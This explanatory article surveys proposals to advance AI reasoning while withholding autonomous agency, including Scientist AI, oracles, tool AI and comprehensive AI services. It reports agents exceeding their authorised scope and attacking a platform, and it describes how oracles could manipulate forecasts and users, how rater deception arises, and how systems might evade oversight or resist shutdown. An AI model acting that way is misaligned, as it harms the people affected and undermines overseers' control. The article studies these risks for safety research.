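# Advancing AI reasoning and science while withholding long-horizon autonomy

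## Reasoning, action and the idea of separating them

Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, want developers to keep improving AI systems' reasoning while limiting what those systems can do unsupervised. Developers would still make a model better at mathematics, science and weighing evidence, but would deliberately not train or equip it for autonomous agency, which means pursuing a goal through many actions in the world without a person approving each one.

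A drug trial shows the difference. Suppose a company has a compound that may lower blood pressure. One model reads the published pharmacology, picks a range of doses, calculates how many patients the trial needs, writes the rule for stopping early if patients do badly, hands the protocol to the company's medical staff and stops. A second model writes the same protocol, then books the laboratory, orders the compound, emails hospitals to recruit patients and reads the results as they arrive. In week six, without being asked, it drops the lowest dose and adds a new one. The two models may have the same knowledge of pharmacology and statistics. Supporters of the proposal want developers to make the first model as good as they can and hold off on the second.

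Both models do long-horizon work, meaning work that has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or longer. A good protocol, for example, can take a team weeks. The proposal would allow very long chains of thought, provided that people decide what to do with the result, so it does not separate tasks by length.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for separating reasoning from action. They argue that the most serious dangers of AI, up to an irreversible loss of human control, are closely tied to systems that combine high capability with agency. They also argue that a system can generate hypotheses and design good experiments without human-like agency. They propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate probabilities rather than act.

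### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, called parameters. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who led the Scientist AI proposal, explained how developers adjust these parameters in a September 2026 post (Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*).

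In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to imitate what people have written, along with related images and videos. For text, that means predicting how a truncated passage continues. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage, and Bengio judges that it already exceeds what any single human knows. The people who wrote the texts were pursuing their own goals, so the patterns the network reproduces partly reflect those goals.

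The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces some behaviour, a procedure scores it, and the developer's software adjusts the network to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Bengio distinguishes three regimes by what they reward.

In reasoning training, the model writes a private chain of thought before it answers, and the reward depends on whether the answer is right. This requires problems with checkable answers, such as a sum with a known result. The model does not need to interact with anything outside its own text.

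Agentic training rewards a model for completing tasks by using software tools or dealing with people. In a typical exercise, the model might be given a broken program and a command line, and rewarded only if the program passes its tests at the end. The reward depends on the state of an environment after a series of actions.

Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of, or that AI systems trained to predict human ratings score highly. Bengio considers this a vague target, because a model can also raise its score by flattering or deceiving the raters.

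The proposal looks feasible because reasoning and agentic training are distinct regimes, so a developer could in principle run the first and skip the second. But Bengio applies the term "goal-seeking" to the products of reinforcement learning in general. Such training favours networks that compute the effects of their actions and select the ones that lead to certain goals, and the network keeps behaving after training as if rewards were still coming. (He uses "seek" as shorthand for a mechanism, as when we say a plant seeks sunlight, and makes no claim about consciousness.) Dropping agentic training would therefore remove a model's practice at acting, but it is much less clear that it would remove the goal-seeking.

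Bengio and colleagues further complicate the distinction between reasoning and action by classing planning as a special kind of reasoning that predicts which sequence of actions will succeed best. The model that writes the trial protocol does this on the company's behalf, and much of the dispute over the proposal is about how far that skill is from the ability to carry out the plan.

### What a scaffold does

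A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To make it act, developers use a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly, carries out its outputs as actions and feeds the results back to it.

For example, a programmer asks for a fix to a calendar program that crashes every February. The scaffold sends the model this request, a list of the available tools and the format for invoking them. The model returns text that includes a command, in that format, to run the program's tests. The command has no effect until the scaffold picks it out of the text and runs it on a computer. The scaffold then captures the computer's output, such as a failure at line 212, in the function that counts the days in a month. This output is the observation. The scaffold adds it to the record of everything so far and calls the model again with the whole record as input. Because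 the input now contains the failure, the model returns a different command, perhaps one that opens the file at line 212. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or text.

How capable a model appears depends partly on the quality of its scaffold. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how METR prepares a new model for testing. Before the real test, staff try the model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a suitable scaffold from several existing ones and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Researchers call this elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training.

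The scaffold in the loop needs no intelligence, and a person can stand in for it. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn even their non-agentic system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding it the resulting observations. They treat this as misuse, which developers and governments would have to prevent through technical guardrails, security measures and law. So nobody can guarantee the absence of agency by inspecting the model alone.

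If the scaffold pauses the loop before every command for the programmer's approval, the system uses tools but lacks autonomous agency in the sense defined above. If the programmer switches the pause off, the system has autonomous agency, even though its model and tools are the same.

### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues define an agent as something that observes its environment and acts in it to achieve goals. They say that agency comes in degrees, and that the degree depends on three factors.

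Intelligence covers knowledge and the reasoning that uses it. Affordances are the actions open to a system, such as running code, sending messages or moving a robot, and they determine how much it can affect the world. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world without affordances. Goal-directedness is a system's tendency to choose outputs because they bring about one outcome rather than another.

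Four familiar kinds of software rate very differently on the three pillars. The ratings below are rough judgements because no pillar has an agreed scale.

| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Minimal: arithmetic only | Minimal: digits on a display | None: it returns the same sum whatever follows from it |
| Chess engine | Very high, but in one game | Very low: legal moves on a board | High within the game: it picks moves because they lead to a win |
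| Chatbot without tools | High and broad | Low: text that a person may or may not act on | Moderate: training has favoured answers that raters approve of |
| Coding agent | High and broad | High: commands, files, often the internet | High: it works through obstacles towards a finished task |

The chess engine shows that a strongly goal-directed system can be harmless if it can affect only the board. Goal-directedness can also be hard to detect, because a system can have a goal without carrying out any explicit search. Bengio and colleagues point out that some chess programs explicitly search through possible lines of play, while a trained neural network can propose a move at once because training has built a form of planning into its behaviour.

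The chatbot's affordances are low but not zero. Even an AI confined to an isolated computer can influence the world through what it tells its operators, and more persuasive systems have more influence. Internet access greatly expands what an AI can do. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating an internet-only system as tightly restricted, because human hackers achieve a lot online and the leader of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

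The last two rows of the table may describe the same network, which is a chatbot when used through a chat window and a coding agent when connected to a scaffold with a command line. The large increase in affordances comes entirely from the software around the model. The increase in goal-directedness comes partly from agentic training and partly from the task, which specifies an end state to reach rather than a question to answer.

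The proposal is to raise the first pillar as far as possible and limit one or both of the others. Bengio and colleagues also mention making an AI less agentic by narrowing its knowledge to a single domain, which lowers the first pillar, or by ensuring that it can plan only over a short horizon. But a narrow system loses much of the appeal of a general scientific assistant, and a model that cannot plan far ahead would struggle with the trial protocol.

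It matters which of the other two pillars, affordances or goal-directedness, a developer limits. A company that offers a strong reasoning model without tools has limited its affordances. Outsiders can check this fairly easily by listing the tools, but anyone with a scaffold and access to the model can undo the limit. Scientist AI is mainly meant to limit goal-directedness. If that worked, the system would have no outcome of its own to work towards, even with tools, but nobody could confirm this just by listing its tools.

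### The time horizon

The most widely cited measure of how far AI agents have come is METR's time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. To obtain it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a collection of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs a model, inside a scaffold, six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length. In a simple version of that curve,

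p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where t is the human time, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and a and b are numbers that the data determine. The chance equals one half where a − b ln t = 0, so the time horizon is t = e^(a/b). METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. With b = 1, for instance, it would be a quarter of the 50% figure.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. Frontier models can now finish tasks with checkable answers that take a human expert about a full working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the update. That figure is rough because most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimated rather than measured. It also does not apply to work that calls for judgement.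 When METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff found none of the results good enough to use.

METR presents the horizon as a measure of task difficulty, so a horizon of one working week does not mean that a model runs alone for a week. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A model also does not have a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. When METR tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks close to its horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length is based on the time a capable newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, would need, rather than someone who already knows the project.

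Equal multiples of the horizon are not equally hard to achieve either. The simple curve assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty barely changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost linearly elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

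What makes a task long matters most for the question of separating reasoning from action. METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them side by side. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem. In a 2025 podcast interview, METR researcher David Rein explained this approach by noting that models could by then solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can, yet often failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight (Filan, in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*). He hoped that task length, apart from the expertise a task requires, comes closer to the number of actions involved and so to "something like agency". He called this an open question, and one of his own examples shows why. The model must find two inputs that give the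 same output under a modified version of MD5, an old algorithm for fingerprinting data. Rein described this task as heavier on expertise than on successive actions. A long time horizon is thus evidence of ability on long tasks in general, but it does not measure reasoning and acting separately.

### Where things stand in December 2026

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on building generalist agents. Agents have since become the main product. OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, is mostly about tasks the model does, such as filling in forms, updating customer records, installing and testing software by itself, and hunting for apartments. OpenAI invites customers to delegate tasks with more confidence in the model's judgement. The same model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced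 mathematics, so a customer who wants the reasoning also gets the agent. Other firms build on the model too. The company behind Devin, a coding product, was adding it to Devin's own scaffold on launch day.

OpenAI has responded to misbehaving agents by training better-behaved ones. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face earlier in 2026, the company built a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when it faces a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. If such results hold up outside the test, they weaken the case for giving up agents altogether. Bengio, however, expects such misbehaviour to grow more severe as capabilities rise, unless developers revisit the principles by which they train their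 most advanced models.

Either way, a leading developer that adopted the proposal today would have to stop something it already does. It would have to leave agentic training out of its next model or withdraw tools that customers already pay for.

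## Proposals for capable systems that do not act on their own

Researchers proposed restricting how capable AI systems act long before any system could do a week of a programmer's work. Some proposals forbid any action beyond giving an answer or showing a plan. Others allow action but keep it short and confined to one task. The most recent, from Microsoft, allows agents but keeps them under human control.

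### Forbidding action

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the oracle, an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. They worried that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could steer the future towards flawed goals. Preventing this in general had proved harder than researchers expected, so they studied this narrower design and found that even an oracle would be difficult to control.

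An oracle can be as intelligent as its builders can make it, but it can act only by producing text. It may still have goals, and even a modest goal can cause trouble. Suppose developers reward an oracle only for accurate forecasts, and a newspaper asks it whether a certain bank will fail this month. If it answers yes, depositors read the forecast and withdraw their money, and the bank fails. The oracle is then more likely to be right if it answers yes, even when the bank is sound. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a system that aims only to minimise its future prediction errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable, and to manipulate users into asking questions with predictable answers. They regard an oracle that interacts with a persistent world as an agent whose actions are text.

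One proposed remedy is to score the oracle only on a few randomly chosen answers, which software hides from everyone and scores once events have shown whether they were right. Answers that people read are not scored, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing readers and does best to answer as if nobody will read what it says. This suits forecasts, which software can compare with later events without showing them to anyone, but not the design of a new drug, because nobody can score the design without reading it and making the drug.

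Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted to remove the goals as well. He set out what he called tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critical review of a nonprofit that hoped to build superintelligent agents with safe goals. A reader reposted the relevant part as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* so that people could debate it separately. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one and leaves the driver to take it or change the settings. He described tools and agents as programs that share a first step and differ in the second:

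1. Calculate which action A would give the highest value of some parameter P, using an existing data set D.
2. A tool then shows the user A, its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. An agent carries out A.

Karnofsky thought researchers had been picturing oracles as agents in a box. Such an oracle tries to maximise a utility function, which scores outcomes, and its builders must either contain it by force or design the function well enough that the oracle answers helpfully. The tool he proposed has no such function. It is instructed to calculate an answer and then display it, and neither step gives it a reason to mislead the user. If more data would improve the answer, the tool recommends collecting it. Karnofsky would let a tool collect some data without review once people had seen that the review was unnecessary, so his proposal allows autonomy to grow in one area at a time.

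Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the display step hid much of the difficulty, because people often cannot check a plan. If someone asks Deep Blue, the chess computer, why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. A developer could make the system favour plans that people understand, but it would then be choosing explanations for their effect on the user. If it scores explanations by how well things turn out, it may give the user a false explanation that leads to a good result. If it scores them by whether the user's beliefs prove accurate, it has the same incentive as the oracle in the bank example.

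This objection matters most for plans that people cannot check. A statistician can recompute the number of patients in a trial protocol and reject a wrong number, whatever produced it. Yudkowsky also doubted Karnofsky's claim that nearly all software already works as a tool. Cars apply stability control without first suggesting it to the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because the delay of consulting a person would outweigh the value of the advice. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, and Stuart Armstrong, of the oracle paper, later argued that tools would lose out to agents or become agents themselves.

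### Shortening action

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to limit the scope of each task. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of services that each do a bounded job and together provide general ability, so no single system needs to be a general agent. Some of these services develop new ones. When a client needs something that no existing service does, the development services interpret the request, suggest designs, then build and test a new product under human guidance.

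Drexler's main example was language translation. A translation system takes in a text, returns a translation, and the episode ends. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve its work, so it might need a superhuman understanding of the world. But if developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, any computation it spends on something other than translating counts against it. Drexler linked the drive to acquire resources and avoid shutdown to goals with an indefinite scope and time horizon. If a system's goal is limited to translating the current text, continuing to run afterwards does nothing to achieve it.

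Drexler would let services act, but would withhold open-ended goals and self-modification. He counted the planning and guidance in a self-driving car as services, and stable, task-focused agents as one kind of product. Each service stays fixed while it is in use. A separate development process upgrades it, and developers can test it thoroughly before use.

Drexler also proposed a way to avoid manipulative advice. Let V be the value of what eventually happens. An adviser that chooses the message m with the highest E[V | show m], the expected value if the client sees m, can score higher by manipulating the client. Drexler's adviser instead estimates E[V | client does a] for each option a, and lists the options with their drawbacks and risks. Persuading the client to choose a particular option does not improve its score. Drexler admitted that competition might still favour advisers whose messages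 have a perverse appeal.

A related idea, which Genewein and colleagues call myopic AI, is to shorten the period over which a system optimises. They think a system rewarded only for immediate results could avoid seeking resources or protecting itself, at least to some degree.

Drexler's scheme is weak as a restraint because it relies on a prediction about companies' incentives. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he labelled it "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He expected services to deliver whatever general agents could, leaving companies little incentive to build the riskier agents. That prediction has not held up well, since general agents have become the leading companies' main product. Drexler did warn that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to build, and that researchers needed to study how to prevent agent-like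 behaviour from emerging in a system of services.

### What early language models showed

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2, an early language model, a month after Drexler's report. GPT-2 and its 2020 successor, GPT-3, were trained only to continue text. GPT-3 could still translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code, and it did nothing between requests.

GPT-3 had considerable breadth without being designed as an agent organised around a utility function. This was evidence against an assumption many people had made in 2012, that a general AI would be such an agent. Karnofsky had complained that his opponents built the assumption into their definition of AI.

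But language models did not fit Karnofsky's description of a tool either. He expected programmers to write separate steps for considering actions and scoring them, so that people could see the reasoning. Nobody writes those steps in a language model. Any comparison of options happens in billions of parameters that developers cannot simply read. Developers can still separate execution from the model, because execution happens in the scaffold, but they cannot remove a goal from the parameters in the same way. Drexler's picture also needed revising, because a single network now did many jobs that he had assigned to specialised services.

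No one could tell from the early models whether a far more capable system would stay passive, because these models were bad at long plans. Their passivity may have come from a lack of skill as much as from a lack of goals. They were also a misleading guide to what companies would build. Karnofsky had argued that a tool should be the default picture of general AI, yet developers added scaffolds and agentic training once models were good enough to make agents useful. Yudkowsky came closer to predicting that choice in his remarks about cars and trading programs.

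### Proposals since agents arrived

By March 2025, AI companies were informally calling 2025 the "year of the agent". That month Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments legally bar companies from building systems that combine three properties at or above top human level: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). The ban would last until people know how to build such systems safely and have decided together to do so.

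Systems with fewer of these properties could continue. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre gives as examples an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and AlphaGo, which is superhuman but plays only Go. Systems with two of the properties would need more careful management. He explicitly allows smart, general, passive oracles, which comes close to the proposal to advance reasoning without autonomy. He also allows developers to combine components into a broadly capable whole, as Drexler would, provided people can monitor how the parts work together.

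Aguirre calls a system controllable only if people are centrally involved in what it does and do not delegate key decisions to it. Where it does act alone, its makers must also guarantee limits on its actions, by which he means they must state the probability of failure and justify that figure. The strongest justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre calls extending such proofs to AI very ambitious.

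Aguirre's enforcement measures are less precise than his definition. He would have governments track the computing power that companies use for AI and set hard caps on it, both for training models and for running them. Developers of systems with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless, while more limited systems would get legal protection from it. The liability rule distinguishes agents from passive systems, but the caps apply to both, so an oracle that exceeded them would be illegal even if it could only answer questions. Aguirre also judges tools to be "probably manageable" only while they remain comparable to the best systems of early 2025, which today's models have overtaken. His proposals would therefore restrain reasoning as well as action, and he accepts that they would delay cures for diseases.

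Microsoft's approach is much more permissive. In September 2026 the company published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The education-technology magazine THE Journal covered it that month in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft puts human control ahead of a model's capability, autonomy and task completion. A model would have to let people shut it down, and to fail at a task if it could finish only by getting around a rule. Suppose an agent is running the blood-pressure trial and concludes in week six that the lowest dose is useless. If the rules require a doctor's approval for any change and no doctor replies, the agent would have to leave the dose alone, even if the trial fails as a result.

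The agent keeps its tools and can work for weeks, so the arrangement depends on whether training makes the model follow the ranking. If training fails, the agent already has accounts and commands it could use to do damage, whereas an oracle with bad goals can still only produce text. OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra suggests that developers can train models to respect some limits of this kind. Microsoft had not yet trained a model on its draft at the time of publication, and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

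### Possible in theory, unlikely in the market

Genewein and colleagues consider whether human-level general AI has to be agentic. They conclude that it is "theoretically possible to decouple high-level cognitive capability from agency", and mention oracles, myopic AI and Bengio's Scientist AI as ways to attempt it. But they also expect the most consequential systems to combine the two as fully autonomous agents. They expect this because human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in use, which gives developers and customers an incentive to remove human involvement.

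This forecast about incentives comes from employees of a company that builds agents, who acknowledge that they treat non-agentic AI only superficially. But it fits what companies have sold since 2025. If it is right, these limits will not last unless someone keeps imposing them, and the proposals assign that job to different people.

| Proposal | Intelligence kept | Actions withheld | Goals withheld | Who decides |
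|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI | Any level, on any subject | Everything except answering questions | None necessarily; builders contain the goals or try to choose safe ones | The people who read the answers |
| Tool AI | Any level, on any subject | Carrying out the plan | Any utility function of the system's own | The user, who picks from the options on display |
| Comprehensive AI services | Superhuman, spread over many services | Anything outside a bounded task; self-modification | Open-ended goals about the indefinite future | Clients and developers, who choose the tasks |
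| *Keep the Future Human* | High, but within caps on computing power | Independent action by systems that are also highly general and intelligent | None separately | Governments set the limits; people make the key decisions |
| Microsoft's draft code | As much as Microsoft can build without weakening human control | Resisting shutdown; getting round rules | Any goal that would outrank human control | Microsoft sets the ranking; people can stop the model |

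## How Scientist AI is meant to predict without acting

Scientist AI is an attempt to keep a neural network from acquiring goals during training, because developers cannot easily remove them afterward. The 2025 proposal sketched a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, that June to build the system, and its researchers have since published two fuller versions. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) described a generator that proposes hypotheses and an estimator that assigns them probabilities. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) renamed these the explainer and the predictor, formalized the design mathematically and proved a safety theorem about it.

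### From a journal article to an answer

Suppose the company with the blood-pressure compound wants to know whether 20 milligrams a day will lower patients' blood pressure by at least 5 points within 12 weeks. Call that statement y and the background information the company supplies x.

Before Scientist AI can answer questions, LawZero has to rewrite its training data. Suppose the compound's inventors published an article claiming that it works. An ordinary language model learns to reproduce the article's sentences, whereas Scientist AI would learn from a record that the inventors made this claim in a particular journal on a particular date. Bengio and colleagues call this rewriting contextualization. It presents only direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as plain facts, and turns everything else into a record of who said what. Fornasiere and colleagues point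 out that if the internet filled up with pages saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would come to repeat the claim, and every new page would make the fault harder to repair. After contextualization, the model would treat those pages only as evidence about the people who wrote them.

The rewriting is also meant to keep the network from picking up human writers' goals, as an ordinary model does. Training a network to explain why somebody wrote a sentence should make it less likely to adopt the writer's aims.

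Next comes the predictor, a neural network that returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before any data come in, and D_n is the set of n rewritten records. The prior favours causal explanations that take less text or code to state. No computer could work out P_n exactly, so Q only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues use "honest" to mean that the predictor's only target is P_n. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has little data.

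The explainer supplies intermediate hypotheses. For the company's question, one hypothesis, M, might be that the compound relaxes artery walls at this dose. The predictor estimates the probability of M, then the probability of y if M is true and if M is false. To use invented figures, if Q(M | x) is 0.7, and y has a probability of 0.8 when M is true and 0.1 when it is false, the probability of y is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. In practice, the system would sample several sets of hypotheses and average the results. The company gets the hypotheses along with the final probability, so its pharmacologists can object to the hypotheses.

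When a question involves a record of someone's claim, the explainer must include the truth of that claim among its hypotheses. Otherwise the predictor might learn a lot about what people say but very little about what is true. The explainer is otherwise free to be inventive. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because only the predictor has to be neutral. They compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

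Before releasing the 0.59, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail. It uses the predictor again, this time to estimate the chance of a harmful event H, which the designers have defined in advance. It compares the chance of H if it releases the answer with the chance if it releases nothing:

Δ = logit Q(H | release 0.59) − logit Q(H | release nothing), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns a marker meaning "no prediction". Δ is about 0.69 when risk rises from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, and almost the same when it rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, so the rule responds to proportional increases even when the harm is unlikely. The blood-pressure answer would presumably pass. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, an explainer for general readers, describes an answer that would not. A user asks whether a certain procedure will yield five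 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure will lead to harm, so the user gets no number.

The comparison assumes that not answering is the safe choice. That is reasonable for questions about toxins, but less so when a hospital asks whether a drug is causing liver failure. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

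The company's staff use the 0.59 to decide whether to run the trial, and the system does not try to persuade them to run it. If two theories explain the past data equally well, the system averages over both and has no goal of finding the experiment that would distinguish them, so someone has to ask which experiment would.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

None of this would help much if training gave the predictor preferences about outcomes. Bengio argues that a system trained to achieve almost any goal has a reason to stay in operation, because doing so helps it achieve the goal. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this through consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of a model's deployed outputs never influence how developers adjust or select the model.

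The rule applies to the score that training tries to improve, the procedure that updates the parameters, and the choice of which saved version of the network to keep. None of these may depend on what happens after people receive the answers, or on what anyone expects or wants to happen then. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes, such as rewarding a model when a customer's project succeeds. LawZero also could not keep the version whose forecasts turned out best after release, because a forecast can turn out well by changing events. A developer that followed the rule strictly could not choose between versions of the predictor by watching how customers respond, as many software companies do with their products.

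The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. If the company runs its trial and the compound fails, the result can enter a larger data set used to train a later predictor, which learns from it only as evidence about the compound. The result cannot be used to adjust the predictor that made the forecast.

Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical version of the rule: if the prior treats two futures identically, swapping their labels must not change how training proceeds. They illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a number line. The chance of a step to the right equals the probability the predictor announces, provided that it is between a quarter and three quarters. Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the marker to +10 without ever being wrong. A consequence-invariant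 predictor could not, because any pull towards +10 on one side of the line would have to be matched by an equal pull towards −10 on the other. It could still hold the marker at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

So the mathematical version protects only against outcomes that have an equally likely counterpart. Bengio and colleagues add that this version is hard to test from a model's behaviour, and that they have not yet worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

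### Predictions that change what they predict

The oracle in the bank example had an incentive to make its own forecast come true. The proposed remedy is to score only answers that nobody reads, which does not suit a system whose answers people need to see.

Scientist AI's training replaces the question "will the bank fail?" with a family of hypothetical questions: if you were to announce a probability q, how likely would the bank be to fail? Since the question fixes the announcement, the predictor gains nothing by choosing one announcement over another. The scaffold then looks for a value of q that remains correct once people have heard it:

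q = Q(bank fails | the system announces q).

When announcing a forecast affects the outcome, there may be several accurate forecasts. Suppose the system is asked how likely a bank is to fail. If it announces 5%, depositors might stay calm, leaving the real chance at 5%. If it announces 90%, they might rush to withdraw, and the real chance might then be 90%. Choosing between these forecasts largely decides whether the bank survives. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to the scaffold, under written rules that auditors can inspect, rather than to the model's billions of parameters. A rule could, for example, be to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest the forecast that commits least about the future.

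Sometimes no forecast would be correct once released. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank whenever the forecast chance of failure exceeds 50%, and the bank's actual chance of failing is 10% with a rescue and 80% without one. If the forecast is 80%, the regulator rescues the bank and the chance is 10%, but if the forecast is 10%, there is no rescue and the chance is 80%. The scaffold may then release the value with the smallest error. Here that is 50%, which is 30 points too low because the regulator doesn't rescue the bank at exactly 50%.

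The method also depends on the predictor answering the hypothetical questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues called an open problem in March. The July paper suggests training on artificial cases in which announcements affect events. How well this training would carry over to real depositors is unknown. But the approach does answer the Google DeepMind researchers' point that a system that aims to reduce its future errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable. Scientist AI is scored on a fixed data set, so changing the future can't improve its score.

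### What the safety theorem bounds

A predictor that perfectly matched the Bayesian posterior would have no goals, but training never produces one. It produces a long series of imperfect predictors, one of which might be dangerous. The theorem in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* puts an upper bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor at every step of training.

To state it, fix a harmful event H, such as the system escaping human oversight, and a level of extra risk that the designers will tolerate. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H above that level, compared with a system that never answers anything. Then sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, a number that measures how far their answers depart from the posterior. Two quantities matter:

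- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the parameters are random, before training.
- C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

The theorem is then

Pr(the predictor at step t is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If one predictor in a billion were dangerous at the start and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million. The proof is that the dangerous share within each band cannot exceed C × R, so the average over all bands cannot exceed it either. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this is simple algebra once one accepts that C has a limit. The safety case depends on the claim that C and R are both small.

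They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. For example, the predictor might be the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H might be severe harm to 100 initially healthy users, each of whom the chatbot gradually makes more vulnerable over 100 critical turns of conversation. For H to happen, the guardrail would have to wrongly judge all 10,000 turns safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

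They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal towards H. Training can still favour dangerous predictors by accident if they share some feature that it rewards.

### How well the assumptions hold up

The chatbot figure depends on errors being independent. The theorem does not assume this, and it seems unlikely because neural networks tend to make the same mistake in similar situations. A predictor that failed to recognise slow emotional manipulation could let all 10,000 turns through because of that one blind spot, and one network in a hundred might have such a blind spot. The paper's technical appendix acknowledges that harmful errors can stop being rare if they lie in directions that the loss hardly penalises. To make the loss penalise such errors more, Bengio and colleagues require that a minimum share of the training questions be about harm. It is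 not known how large a share would be enough.

The argument about C faces a similar difficulty. Good predictors are also vanishingly rare among random networks, but training finds them because the loss steers it towards them. So it matters a great deal whether danger comes along with something the loss rewards. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described one way this could happen. A network might develop an internal search process with its own aim because searching helps it score well. Bengio's team replies that such a process would have to appear in the explainer's hypotheses or keep up a pattern of false estimates that the loss penalises. This reply gives a reason to expect the problem to be uncommon, but it doesn't provide a figure for C.

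In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the related challenge of making sure that a model's answers reflect what it internally represents. Scientist AI partly addresses this by requiring the predictor's probability to follow from hypotheses stated in plain language. Bengio and colleagues concede that this check might miss representations the system cannot put into words.

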